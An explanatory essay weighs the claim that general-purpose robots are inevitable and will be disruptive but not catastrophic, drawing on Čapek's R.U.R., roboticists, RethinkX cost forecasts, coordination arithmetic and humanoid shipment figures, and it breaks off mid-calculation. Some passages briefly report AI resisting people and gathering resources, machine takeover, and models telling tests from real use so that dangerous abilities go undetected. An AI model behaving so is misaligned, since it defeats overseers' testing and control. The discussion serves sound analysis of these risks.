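# The claim that general-purpose robots are inevitable and will be disruptive but not catastrophic

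## What does the claim say, and who makes it?

A robot is a physical machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them with some autonomy. The first factory robot, Unimate, began pulling hot die-cast parts from a press at a General Motors plant in New Jersey in 1961, and most industrial robots since then have also done one task in one place. A general-purpose robot is one that people can give many different physical tasks, in ordinary surroundings, without rebuilding or reprogramming it for each. Companies are now trying to make such robots, often as humanoids, which are shaped roughly like a person. Robophilosophy's *The Rise of General-purpose Robots* lists Digit, Apollo and Figure 03 as examples and generously calls the type widespread. Alexander (2026), in *Tesla and Amazon are building the workforce a 1921 play imagined*, reports more than $300 million in committed orders for Digit's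 maker and the start of production of Tesla's Optimus, but finds that "the humanoids are mostly still performing".

Many roboticists and technology writers take a moderate view of where this leads. Capable robots are coming whatever anyone does, they will do both good and harm, and they will unsettle society without trying to rule it. People usually offer this as a single opinion, but it contains four claims:

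- General-purpose robots are inevitable.
- Their effects will be mixed.
- They will not seek domination, meaning control over humanity by machines that people cannot reverse.
- In the near term, roughly the next ten years, the result will be disruption and not catastrophe.

Disruption is a large change in work, income or institutions that hurts many people but that a society can absorb and correct. Catastrophe is harm on the scale of mass death, or a lasting loss of people's control over their future.

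### How the four claims come apart

People can choose to stop using a technology that has both good and bad effects. The chemicals known as CFCs were useful but damaged the ozone layer, and governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase them out, even though people still knew how to make them. RethinkX's *Doesn't framing the disruption as inevitable shut down debate* (2026) puts the resulting phase-out of ozone-depleting substances at 98 per cent.

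Mixed effects also don't limit how much harm a technology can do. Aeroplanes made travel cheap, but they were also used to burn cities. Someone in 1910 who correctly predicted "benefits and harms" could not have told from that how bad the harms could get.

The most important distinction is between machines seeking power and catastrophe, because either can happen without the other. An army of obedient robots can carry out a massacre on a commander's orders. A machine might also seek power but be far too weak to get it, in which case the prediction about domination would be wrong but the prediction about the next ten years would still hold. Both cases appear in the play that started the argument.

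### The rebellion story

The Czech writer Karel Čapek wrote the play *R.U.R.* in 1920, and it premiered in January 1921. It introduced the word "robot", from *robota*, the forced labour that a serf owed his lord. In the play, a company on an island manufactures artificial workers and sells them worldwide. The workers eventually revolt and kill every human except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. Films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* later made machine revolts familiar to people who have never heard of Čapek.

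The mass killing in Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* begins well before that revolt triumphs. In the second act the heroine, Helena, recalls that American workers smashed the robots, that people then armed the robots against those workers, and that governments later used the robots as soldiers. She reads in a newspaper that robot troops have killed over 700,000 citizens, "evidently at the order of their commander". A little later a robot called Radius tells her that he wants to be "master over people". Unlike the robots who followed orders, Radius has killed nobody. He has smashed some statues, the household has tied him up, and company rules would send him to the stamping mill.

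The play also includes the moderate claim, made by Domin, who manages the factory. He dismisses the wars as "only passing troubles which are bound to happen" before new conditions settle in, and jokes that bolts and screws would rebel sooner than his robots. The plot proves him wrong, which is not evidence about real machines, but the play shows how early the argument appeared in its modern form.

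Čapek did not expect machinery to rise up. He had imagined his robots as a chemical substitute for living matter, with no metal or cogwheels in them. In *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself* (1996), the translation of a newspaper column from 1935, he rejected "with outright horror" the idea that rebellion could awaken in a machine. He rejected just as firmly the idea that machines could take the place of people, so he supports only half of the case today's roboticists make. His worry was that "the product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands," as he told a London magazine in a remark quoted in Jordan's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*. People can lose control of what they have made in this way even if it has no will.

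### What changes if losing control counts

The verdict depends heavily on whether "catastrophe" includes a lasting loss of control. In *The Painful Truth about AI & Robotics*, Adam Dorr of RethinkX, a think tank that studies technological change, expects that by 2045 machines will do virtually everything better than people and for a tiny fraction of the cost. He hopes that everyone will then retire in luxury. Suppose this happens and nobody dies. If only mass death counts as catastrophe, the moderate claim easily holds, provided the near term can extend to two decades. If lasting loss of control counts too, the verdict depends on whether the retired people can still change the arrangement when they dislike it.

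The wider definition also makes any successful takeover by machines a catastrophe, even a bloodless one, so in that case the predictions about domination and catastrophe are no longer independent. And it includes outcomes in which a few people remain firmly in charge of the robots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. A dictator with a loyal robot police force would fall outside that definition because somebody is still giving the orders, even though the future would be just as lost for everyone else.

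This wider definition of catastrophe is harder to apply than one based on deaths, which are easy to count, because a society may not find out that it has lost the power to change course until it tries. It is still the better definition, since disruption differs from catastrophe only in that people can recover from it.

### The roboticists' answer

The clearest full statement of the moderate view is *Automation, not domination* (Robohub, 2014), by Chad Jenkins, a computer scientist then at Brown University, and Alexandra Peseri, an undergraduate there. They begin with the question of when the robots will take over, which people ask when they learn that someone is a roboticist, and they answer "Never!"

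They start by defining a robot as a machine that automates physical effort, which includes ceiling fans, cruise control and autopilots. (Most of those would not count as robots under a definition that requires sensing and some autonomy.) They argue that machines have matched people only in tightly controlled places such as factories, or in narrow jobs such as vacuuming a floor, because real surroundings are ambiguous to sensors, physical cause and effect is partly random, and social life is complicated. They conclude that it is sensible to combine people and machines, as when automation flies the planned route and a crew handles anything exceptional. They expect work to shift and less-skilled, repetitive jobs to decline, without mass unemployment.

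The danger Jenkins and Peseri take seriously is that people will misuse robots. They point to a man who planned to fly a large remote-controlled aircraft into the Pentagon, and to two researchers who hacked a Ford Escape so that it crashed even when the driver slammed on the brakes. They also worry that the know-how for automated weapons is freely available online. Still, they are confident that robotics will keep advancing because it is "too useful for fear to suppress its progress".

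Much of this has aged well, and misuse deserves the weight they give it. But the "never" in the title covers all future machines, and it rests on a judgement that robots on their own "will not likely" be intelligent enough for sophisticated malice. The misuse argument also weakens the conclusion that robots will not be catastrophic, because people can, as they write, use robots for destruction beyond what any individual could manage, and they do not say what would keep that destruction short of catastrophe. Their examples are a lone sympathiser of terrorists and some hackers, whereas Čapek wrote about misuse by governments.

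Several of the 2014 article's statements about human and machine ability no longer hold. Jenkins and Peseri placed human perception and decision-making "eons beyond" what engineers could automate, and contrasted people with the "scripted, rule-based" logic of machines. Today's leading systems learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, and Bengio and colleagues report that they answer PhD-level science questions as well as specialists do. Jenkins and Peseri also described finding a way into someone else's machine as something that clever people did. Bengio and colleagues describe a competition in which an AI agent, a system that plans and acts towards a goal over many steps, found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software.

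Driving is a more mixed case. Rodney Brooks, a founder of the Roomba maker iRobot and a long-standing critic of inflated claims about robots, reports in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that Waymo now has a licence for about 4,000 driverless taxis in San Francisco. He had ridden in one the night before and complained that it left him at the wrong place. He also notes in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that Waymo keeps remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light. The taxis therefore still rely on a human crew in exceptional situations, although the crew is no longer on board.

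The pessimism about ordinary physical surroundings has held up best. Writing in mid-2026, Brooks knew of no laboratory demonstration of a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its clutter and stairs. He also knew of no reliable demonstration of even one task in the physical care of old people, such as helping someone out of bed. His own company sells a different kind of robot, and he sets a demanding standard, but his claims are specific enough that a rival could disprove them with a video and a few repeat visits.

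### Who else holds it, and who does not

Brooks has made the moderate case for over a decade. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. He thought that thirty years of spectacular luck might produce AI with the intentions of a lizard, while robots would become abundant in homes, farms and hospitals. He added that nobody was really trying to connect a broad understanding of the world to a robot, because the difficulties were so great. That last claim has dated badly, since Alexander reports that OpenAI's general-purpose models are beginning to control robots directly. Brooks now argues more from the pace of change. He maintains that new technologies have needed over fifty years of large-scale use to reshape the world's economy, and that slow change gives people a chance to adapt.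 In *AI/ML Is Not Uniquely Powerful Enough To Need Controlling*, he also observes that engineers could build swarms of killer drones without any AI. He meant this as an argument against regulating AI research, but it is at least as good an argument that a lack of intelligence in machines doesn't prevent terrible uses of them.

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks that talk of the "Singularity", the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence, distracts from the more important idea of "multiplicity". He describes this in *Multiplicity has More Potential Than Singularity* as varied groups of people and machines solving hard problems together. He wants robots because ageing populations do not have enough workers, as he wrote in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025).

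Kate Darling of the MIT Media Lab agrees that robots will not take over, but she disagrees with the others about inevitability. In *Will robots take over?*, Darling (2020) argues that companies decide to replace workers to cut costs, that they could decide to build tools that help workers instead, and that blaming the robots excuses the people responsible.

RethinkX takes nearly the opposite line. The think tank calls the technology effectively unstoppable because cheap robot labour will need no promotion and no single country can veto it. But it says that whether the world gets "shared superabundance or social catastrophe" is overwhelmingly a matter of choice. Dorr dismisses *Terminator* scenarios but warns that the loss of human jobs could destabilise society catastrophically if leaders do not plan for it. Neither text defines "catastrophe", and some of the harms they describe may be severe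 disruption rather than catastrophe. Even so, RethinkX accepts that the technology is inevitable without concluding that catastrophe will be avoided.

The main opponents of the moderate view write about AI in general, which could act through robots or by other means. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a machine far more capable than people could have reason to resist them and gather resources, whatever its final goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the danger comes from machines that pursue a fixed objective their makers have specified badly, and he believes a different design could avoid it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much more pessimistic. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they expect human extinction if superhuman AI is built with anything like present methods.

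The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 experts helped to write, with Russell among its senior advisers, falls between the camps. Bengio and colleagues treat loss of control as a real possibility but judge that current systems lack the capabilities for it. They base this on evidence published before December 2025, which already showed improvement in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. They also found that models had begun to distinguish tests from real use more often, which could let a dangerous ability go undetected in testing. They report that some economists expect new jobs to offset the losses, while others foresee much lower employment and wages. They say that by 2030 progress in AI could stall, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically.

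## Is the arrival of general-purpose robots inevitable?

People who call general-purpose robots inevitable may mean that somebody is bound to invent them, that businesses and households are bound to buy them in large numbers, or that wide use is bound to change society in a particular way, such as by ending most paid work. Reaching one of these stages does not guarantee the next. British and French engineers built Concorde, a supersonic airliner that carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only fourteen entered airline service. Cars spread almost everywhere, but Houston and Amsterdam accommodated them in very different ways.

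### Strong and weak determinism

Technological determinism is the view that technology drives history. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) defines its strong form as the view that technology develops by its own logic and dictates social change. In the weak form, technology pushes hard in one direction, but laws, customs and interests affect whether a society adopts it and what happens if it does.

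*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes a similar split among people who expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks, to transform society. The strong camp is certain that it will, while the weak camp, which includes Nick Bostrom, thinks it likely as long as current trends continue and the technology proves feasible. The strong camp's certainty is much harder to justify. Fisher and Severini recall the historian Henry Adams, who in the 1900s extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction to predict that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

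Strong determinism is easier to defend for the whole world over centuries than for one country over a decade. Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865 limited self-propelled vehicles to 2 mph in towns and required someone to walk 60 yards ahead with a red flag. RethinkX estimates that the law held back the British car industry for some 31 years while France and Germany pulled ahead, and cites this as a warning against banning robots. The warning is fair, and a country that delayed robots for that long would be worse off. But 31 years is about three times the length of the ten-year forecast, so the forecast would be wrong for that country.

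### The argument from cost

RethinkX bases its certainty mainly on a rule about costs. Seba, Dorr and Libby state in *This time, we are the horses* that disruption has always followed when a technology has cut costs at least tenfold compared with the existing system. Their examples include cars, LED bulbs and digital cameras. Horses' share of private vehicle-miles on American roads fell from 95 per cent in 1907 to less than 20 per cent in 1922.

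They then apply the rule to humanoids. A robot that costs $200,000 over its lifetime and works for 20,000 hours provides labour at $10 an hour. They forecast that robots will enter the market below that price and fall to under $1 an hour before 2035 and under $0.10 before 2045. (What robots cost today is a separate question from these forecasts.)

At $10 an hour, though, a robot is ten times cheaper only than a worker who costs $100 an hour, and Seba and colleagues concede that the first robots will be slower and less competent than people. A robot would be ten times cheaper than a $10-an-hour worker only at $1 an hour, a price they expect around 2035. The rule therefore can't establish that robots are inevitable without relying on a price forecast, which might be wrong.

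The evidence for the rule is also incomplete. Seba and colleagues draw on data from hundreds of technology disruptions, which exclude technologies that promised large savings but disrupted nothing. To test whether a tenfold saving always leads to disruption, researchers would have to examine every technology that offered one and count those that caused no disruption.

Prices also depend partly on politics. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, safety oversight has made nuclear plants in the United States ten times as expensive to build. Licensing, liability law or a tax on robots could likewise stop the tenfold saving in the RethinkX rule from reaching buyers. The rule is still a good reason to expect wide use if robots become capable and very cheap, because few employers would ignore a saving of 90 per cent.

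### Simultaneous invention and the Mechanize essay

The boldest recent case for inevitability comes from the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy and would profit from doing so. Their essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers to "help accelerate the inevitable". The essay is therefore also a recruitment pitch, though that doesn't refute its argument.

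Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that people discover technologies in an order that nobody chose, because each one depends on earlier ones. They call this order the tech tree. Their best evidence is how often inventors independently make the same discovery. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both found the modern process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each ran a jet engine in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for almost identical telephone designs on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues add that the Aztecs and the Spanish had similar irrigation, currency, standing armies and street grids after more than 10,000 years of separate development.

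Simultaneous invention is strong evidence about whether general-purpose robots will be invented, but much weaker evidence about whether they will be widely used. If one robotics company gave up tomorrow, others with similar motors and AI models would probably develop the same kind of robot. But two people can invent the same thing at once and still find few buyers.

Barnett and colleagues argue that general-purpose robots will be deployed because they are useful, and that efforts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages. They cite Britain's failure to stop its industrial machinery from being copied abroad and the American attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years. They dismiss the decline of nuclear power as a counterexample because it was easy to give up when people could burn coal or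 gas instead.

General-purpose robots have a substitute too: human workers, who are currently better at most physical jobs. By the essay's own reasoning, robots should be easy to restrain until they become much cheaper or more capable than people, so the argument from the tech tree depends on the argument from cost. Barnett and colleagues also allow that "delaying or regulating" a technology may be possible. This doesn't weaken their claim about where civilisation will eventually end up, but a delay could make a forecast for the next ten years wrong.

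Tamay Besiroglu is also listed in the writing group of the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), which Yoshua Bengio chaired. Its executive summary states that "nothing about the future of AI is inevitable" and that this future depends on societies and governments. Contributors to a large joint report need not agree with every line, and Besiroglu may have changed his mind.

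### Twenty developers

Competition is the hardest of these arguments to answer, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose that twenty developers around the world could each build a capable general-purpose robot, and that each independently has a 0.9 probability of holding back. The probability that all of them hold back is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12.

So the probability that at least one goes ahead is about 0.88, even though each developer is very reluctant. For an even chance that nobody builds the robot, each would have to hold back with a probability of about 0.97. With a hundred developers, each holding back with a probability of 0.9, the chance that they all do falls to roughly 1 in 38,000.

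This is a good argument that somebody will build the robot, but it doesn't show that robots will be everywhere, because on average only two of the twenty developers go ahead. The rest of the case depends on rivalry. RethinkX argues that anyone who abstains gives the advantage to those who don't, and Seba and colleagues apply this to armies as well as firms. They point out that a humanoid capable of productive work can also serve a military, so a country with a large robotic workforce also has a large robotic army. A government that distrusts its neighbour may want robots even if its own employers are indifferent.

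The figure of 0.12 depends on the twenty decisions being independent. If all twenty developers instead needed a part that only one supplier makes, and that supplier refused to sell with probability 0.9, each developer would be as likely to stop as before. But they would all stop together, so the probability that all twenty stop would be 0.9.

A law or a treaty can link decisions in the same way, though it may not reach everyone:

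| How the twenty developers decide | Probability that all hold back |
|---|---|
| Each decides independently | 0.12 |
| A treaty makes ten decide together; the other ten decide independently | 0.31 |
| A treaty makes eighteen decide together; the other two decide independently | 0.73 |
| One supplier or law decides for all twenty | 0.90 |

The table assigns a 0.9 probability of holding back to each independent developer and to the group that decides together. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much depends on how many developers stay outside a treaty. With these numbers, a treaty that covers half the developers still leaves odds of more than two to one that somebody goes ahead.

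Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that AI more capable than people is "far from inevitable", partly because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips it needs and governments could enforce limits through them. Such limits would affect robots through the AI models that control them. But the opportunity may not last. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, and that researchers keep publishing efficient ways to train a model across scattered sites.

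The supply of robot bodies is harder to control, since many firms can make cameras, batteries and joints. China makes most of the world's rare-earth magnets, which go into robot motors. But China wants robots too, so it is more likely to ration magnets to its rivals than to withhold them from everyone.

A treaty to freeze robot development would also be hard to negotiate. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes the years just after the Second World War as a rare moment when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race, and even then most of the ambitious proposals failed. One recurring obstacle is that rivals won't think an agreement fair if it locks in one nation's lead. Any freeze on robots would lock in the lead of whichever country was ahead when the treaty was signed.

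Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, objects that the Mechanize essay overlooks how humanity's ability to coordinate could change, and that a better-coordinated civilisation could choose which technologies to develop and in what order. He is right that the essay ignores this possibility, but he would still need to show that coordination will improve faster than robots do.

Governments have much more power over the deployment of robots than over their invention. Nobody can easily stop a foreign laboratory from developing them, but a government can ban them from its own care homes or warehouses, and an inspector can see whether a humanoid is working there. RethinkX is right that no single nation can veto the technology, though each could come close to blocking its use within its own borders.

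### How good are the precedents for restraint?

People have held back from technologies that seemed well worth having. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for cases where someone had a strong incentive to pursue a technology but did not. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger investigated three of them.

The sums are largest for geoengineering, here meaning cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles high into the atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that it could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, yet opposition from climate scientists and activists has effectively prevented even small experiments. Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought forward covid vaccines by more than a month, but the first covid challenge trial took place only after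 regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. AI Impacts attributes this partly to incentives, because the public blames a regulator who approves something harmful but rarely one who rejects something good.

Nuclear power spread unevenly. Italy banned it, Germany decided in 2011 to close its plants, and France kept building. AI Impacts estimates that restrictions have sometimes cost countries tens of billions of dollars and caused thousands of deaths a year. It also describes how restraint can reinforce itself. Nuclear plants at first became cheaper as companies built more, but from about 1970 regulation and public opposition reduced construction, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build plants cheaply and safely.

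Human cloning, biological weapons and supersonic airliners are other cases that often come up. No one is known to have cloned a human being, though scientists have cloned other mammals since the 1990s. Barnett and colleagues reply that cloning would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that a single generation of restraint proves little. Most governments have joined a treaty that bans biological weapons, but the Soviet Union secretly continued its research after joining. Supersonic airliners burned a great deal of fuel, and many countries banned them from flying at supersonic speed over land because of the noise.

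Robots offer their buyers the prospect of direct profit, they are useful in many kinds of work, and firms in many countries are trying to make them. A precedent is informative only to the extent that it shares these features.

| Technology | Who would have gained | Nearest substitute | Match with robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Utilities in part, and everyone who breathes cleaner air | Coal, gas, hydroelectric power | Closest: useful, sold in many countries, open to local bans |
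| Geoengineering | The whole world, with no paying customer | Cutting emissions | Poor |
| Human challenge trials | Patients, and perhaps drug companies | Ordinary trials | Poor: review boards must approve each trial |
| Reproductive cloning | A few would-be parents | Other fertility treatment | Poor: little profit and a strong taboo |
| Biological weapons | Armed forces | Other weapons | Poor for work, better for war |
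| Supersonic airliners | Passengers in a hurry | Ordinary jets | Good only if robots stay expensive |

AI Impacts considers who gains to be the biggest reason to doubt its own cases. Geoengineering might be worth trillions to humanity, but no company can charge humanity for it. A robot's owner, by contrast, would keep the saving if the robot replaced labour at the price RethinkX forecasts. At the 7,000 working hours a year that Seba and colleagues expect, the robot would reach the end of its 20,000-hour life in about three years, and few people have ever had to turn down a personal gain that comes so quickly.

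Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has compiled a much longer list of candidate cases of restraint and rated how strong the restraint was in each and how well it carries over to advanced AI. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he notes that many people at the time thought several of these technologies were inevitable. That is a reason to be wary of confident forecasts, but a technology that failed because it didn't work well enough is not evidence of restraint. Early electric cars lost to petrol at least partly because their batteries were poor. *technological inevitability* (2008) counts the Betamax video recorder among technologies that failed to develop fully, but Betamax lost to a rival that did nearly the same job, so home video still arrived.

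The nuclear precedent suggests that countries would adopt general-purpose robots unevenly, not that the whole world would go without them. Some countries would license robots freely while others kept them out of schools, hospitals or whole trades, and a bad accident could turn a country's public against them for decades. Robots may also spread faster than the precedent suggests, because they can be shipped already built, while a nuclear plant takes years to build.

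### Who chooses the direction?

Even if robots are certain to arrive, people may still decide what kind. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that technology can replace workers or make them more productive, and that the outcome depends on who has the power to choose. Their main example is industrial Britain, where new machinery did little for ordinary wages for decades, until workers gained political rights and unions. Kate Darling similarly objects to blaming robots for decisions that companies make.

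The mechanical tomato harvester is an example of such a choice. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) retells the case from the political theorist Langdon Winner. Researchers at the University of California developed a harvester that was expensive to buy but cheap to run, so it suited large farms. The industry lost an estimated 32,000 jobs. An organisation representing farm workers sued university officials for spending public money on a machine that enriched a few private interests, and many people dismissed the critics as "antitechnology". Some kind of harvester was probably coming, but the university could have spent the money on something that small farms could afford.

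Barnett and colleagues think such choices are temporary. They argue that full automation will eventually beat tools that assist people, because a person with a vacuum cleaner has to be in the room, whereas a thousand humanoids can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. This is persuasive where the customer wants only a clean room, but less so where the customer is paying for a person's company or judgement. Even for cleaning, it doesn't show that general-purpose machines will win, since dishwashers automated much of a household chore and are specialized machines.

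In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize, Drago argues that people can influence which technologies come first by speeding up some relative to others. For robots, that might mean funding patient lifts and powered tools for carers before machines meant to replace carers. A country can do this alone through its research budget and tax rules. Doing it worldwide is harder, and *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) notes that Acemoglu and Johnson, like several other authors who draw lessons for AI from history, don't give international law or institutions the leading role. If each country chooses its own direction, cheap labour-replacing robots from abroad could undercut that choice.

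### Does saying so make it so?

Many critics think that calling a technology inevitable helps bring it about. Fisher and Severini explain the mechanism most clearly. They argue that people who believe a powerful technology is coming have a reason to race for it, and that if such AI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was. In the example of the twenty developers, suppose each becomes convinced that a rival will build the robot anyway, and its probability of holding back drops from 0.9 to 0.7. The chance that all twenty hold back then falls from 0.12 to less than 0.001.

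Leach looked for the effect in politics by analysing six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She found that industry witnesses and senators described the technology as unstoppable. William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a proposed pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach concludes that belief in inevitability led him to treat a pause as unfeasible.

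Her quotations show that the belief was common at the hearings, but not where it came from. Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have picked up the phrase from Dally's testimony. Blumenthal might have reached his view by counting votes. Still, a legislator who thinks a pause is impossible is unlikely to draft one, wherever he got the idea.

RethinkX has answered this charge by describing "inevitable" as a forecast based on economics, not a judgement about what ought to happen. It argues that using the word shifts debate from whether the robots will arrive, which it considers settled, to open questions about how to share the gains, how to protect people, and which applications to ban, possibly including lethal autonomous weapons. Its model is the Montreal Protocol, the agreement on CFCs.

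The distinction between forecasting something and wanting it is sound, and a forecast can be true even if it discourages people. But the Montreal Protocol is an odd example, because governments stopped nearly all production of CFCs rather than just managing their harms, with the help of a chemical industry that found substitutes. RethinkX says nobody can exercise that kind of collective veto over robots.

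Seba and colleagues at RethinkX also urge governments to devote "a non-trivial fraction of their entire GDP" to humanoid robotics. They write that there is "no time to lose" and predict that the future will belong to the societies that deploy the robots fastest. A government that followed this advice would be spending public money to make the forecast come true, which would give its rivals another reason to do the same.

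## How close are general-purpose robots, and what do they cost?

RethinkX's forecast that robot labour will cost under $1 an hour assumes that robots can do the work. In late 2026 a company can buy a humanoid for about the price of a car, but nearly every humanoid used in industry does one task in one place. How disruptive robots can be over the next ten years depends on how fast that changes, and on whether the robots then cost less than the people who do the work now.

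### From an instruction to a movement

Older industrial robots repeat movements that an engineer has programmed, so each part has to arrive in the same position every time. Newer robots often run a vision-language-action model, which is an AI model that takes in camera images and a spoken or written instruction and puts out robot movements. If someone asks such a robot to put a mug in the sink, roughly the following happens:

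1. Cameras photograph the kitchen, and sensors in the joints measure the position of the robot's arms.
2. Software cuts each picture into small patches and converts the patches, the instruction and the joint positions into lists of numbers.
3. A neural network processes all these numbers together. Developers usually start from a network that has already learned from text and pictures on the internet, so it can recognise kinds of mug that no robot has ever handled.
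4. The network puts out a short sequence of movements, often about a second's worth, which specifies how far to move and turn the hand and how far to close the gripper.
5. A simpler, faster control program converts the sequence into currents for the motors and corrects small errors many times a second.
6. The cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats until the mug is in the sink.

Google DeepMind's RT-2, an early model of this kind from 2023, produced movements the way a chatbot produces words. It divided the range of each movement into 256 steps and predicted the step numbers one after another. Many later models generate a whole sequence of movements at once as smooth curves, which suits fast, continuous motion better.

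General-purpose AI models, which nobody designed for robots, have recently become good at controlling them too. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra beat the best specialised vision-language-action models at handling objects, and that Google's Argon taught a humanoid to play cornhole, a game of throwing beanbags at a hole in a board.

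A high score on a written test is weak evidence that a model can run a robot, because knowing what to do and seeing what is in front of the robot are separate skills. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models nearly always responded well to everyday situations described in words, but often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling a simulated robot in the same situations.

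### Where the training data come from

The most direct way to teach a robot is to have a person operate it by remote control, or teleoperation. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Rodney Brooks quotes a description of this method by Benjie Holson, his colleague at the robot maker Robust.AI. Operators either move one robot by hand while another copies it, or wear a virtual-reality headset and steer the arms with controllers. They record an activity of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times. A training program then adjusts a neural network to bring the movements it proposes closer to those the operators made.

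Filming people at work is much cheaper. According to Brooks, the humanoid maker Figure plans to train its robots on everyday first-person video, and Tesla's workers wear helmets and backpacks fitted with five cameras while they fold T-shirts or pick things up. But video shows where a hand went but not how hard it pressed, and software still has to translate human finger movements into ones a robot's hand can make.

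Developers can also train robots in simulation, where thousands of virtual copies can practise at once without being damaged by falls. This works well for walking and running, because simulators can model a rigid leg hitting a hard floor fairly accurately. It works less well when a sleeve turns inside out or a plug catches on the edge of a socket, because small errors in the simulated friction or stiffness can lead the network to learn movements that fail on a real robot.

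Robot training data is harder to collect than text. AI companies could use billions of web pages that people had already written for other reasons, but nobody had been recording the forces in their fingers while they washed dishes. A robot also gathers experience only in real time, and what it learns with one kind of hand may not transfer to another.

Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. By a rough calculation, a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 80,000 years to read them all, which is close to Ken Goldberg's "100,000 year data gap" between robots and language models. A thousand teleoperated robots, each running for 2,000 hours a year, would record about 230 years of movement annually and would need more than 350 years to match that reading time. A hundred thousand robots would need less than four years.

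An hour of reading and an hour of folding laundry don't teach equal amounts, so those figures don't give a reliable timeline. A hundred thousand robots that all moved identical boxes would also record mostly repetitive data. Still, the calculation shows why the gap could close quickly once robots are common, and why companies and governments buy robots that don't yet do enough useful work to justify their price.

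### Who is using robots now?

Around 5 million industrial robots are in use worldwide, according to *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026). Factories installed 542,000 new ones in 2024, more than double the number a decade earlier, according to International Federation of Robotics figures cited in Human Resources Director's *How close are robots to replacing human workers?* (2026).

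Humanoids are far rarer, but their numbers are growing faster. Rachman and colleagues put shipments at about 2,500 in 2024 and cite a projection of around 82,000 for 2026. That projection now looks too high. Counterpoint Research, as reported by HumanoidMegaHub, counted just over 16,000 shipments in the third quarter and just over 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, so manufacturers would have to ship about 44,000 in the fourth quarter to meet it. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) cites a separate estimate of 16,500 for the third quarter. If shipments grow by 45 per cent in the fourth quarter, as they did in the third, the year's total will be about 61,000, more than twenty times the 2024 figure.

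Most of these robots don't do paid work. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports estimates by the market researcher IDC that about 70 per cent of the nearly 25,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to research labs, schools, exhibitions and government centres that collect training data. The other 30 per cent, about 7,500 robots, went into real-world work, up from 16 per cent in 2025. Even that share may overstate how much useful work they do, since Counterpoint attributes most of the third quarter's growth to theme parks, shops and public venues, where humanoids may serve mainly as attractions.

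Companies have put humanoid robots to work in industry, but on narrow tasks. Sellers reports that Digit, the humanoid made by Agility Robotics, has moved more than 100,000 plastic crates at a warehouse in Georgia. Figure retired its robots at BMW's South Carolina plant after they had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts over 11 months. BMW is now testing a different humanoid in Leipzig, and describes humanoids as a supplement to its existing automation.

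A special-purpose machine could do most of this work, and often faster. The commercial case for a humanoid is that the same robot could load metal in the morning and pack boxes in the afternoon without an engineer redesigning the workplace. Neither the tote count nor the South Carolina trial shows whether a robot can switch between jobs this way.

Sellers reports that the research firm Gartner expects fewer than 20 companies to put humanoids into production in factories or supply chains through 2028. IDC expects annual shipments to exceed 750,000 by 2030. Both forecasts could be right if most of the growth comes from homes, shops, laboratories and entertainment, or if it comes rapidly after 2028. Tesla's plans would fit rapid growth after 2028, since it expects to start selling Optimus to other companies only around the end of 2027.

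### Why 99 per cent may not be enough

Rachman and colleagues consider a robot that acts as intended 99 per cent of the time. If it makes 10,000 movements a day, it makes

10,000 × 0.01 = 100

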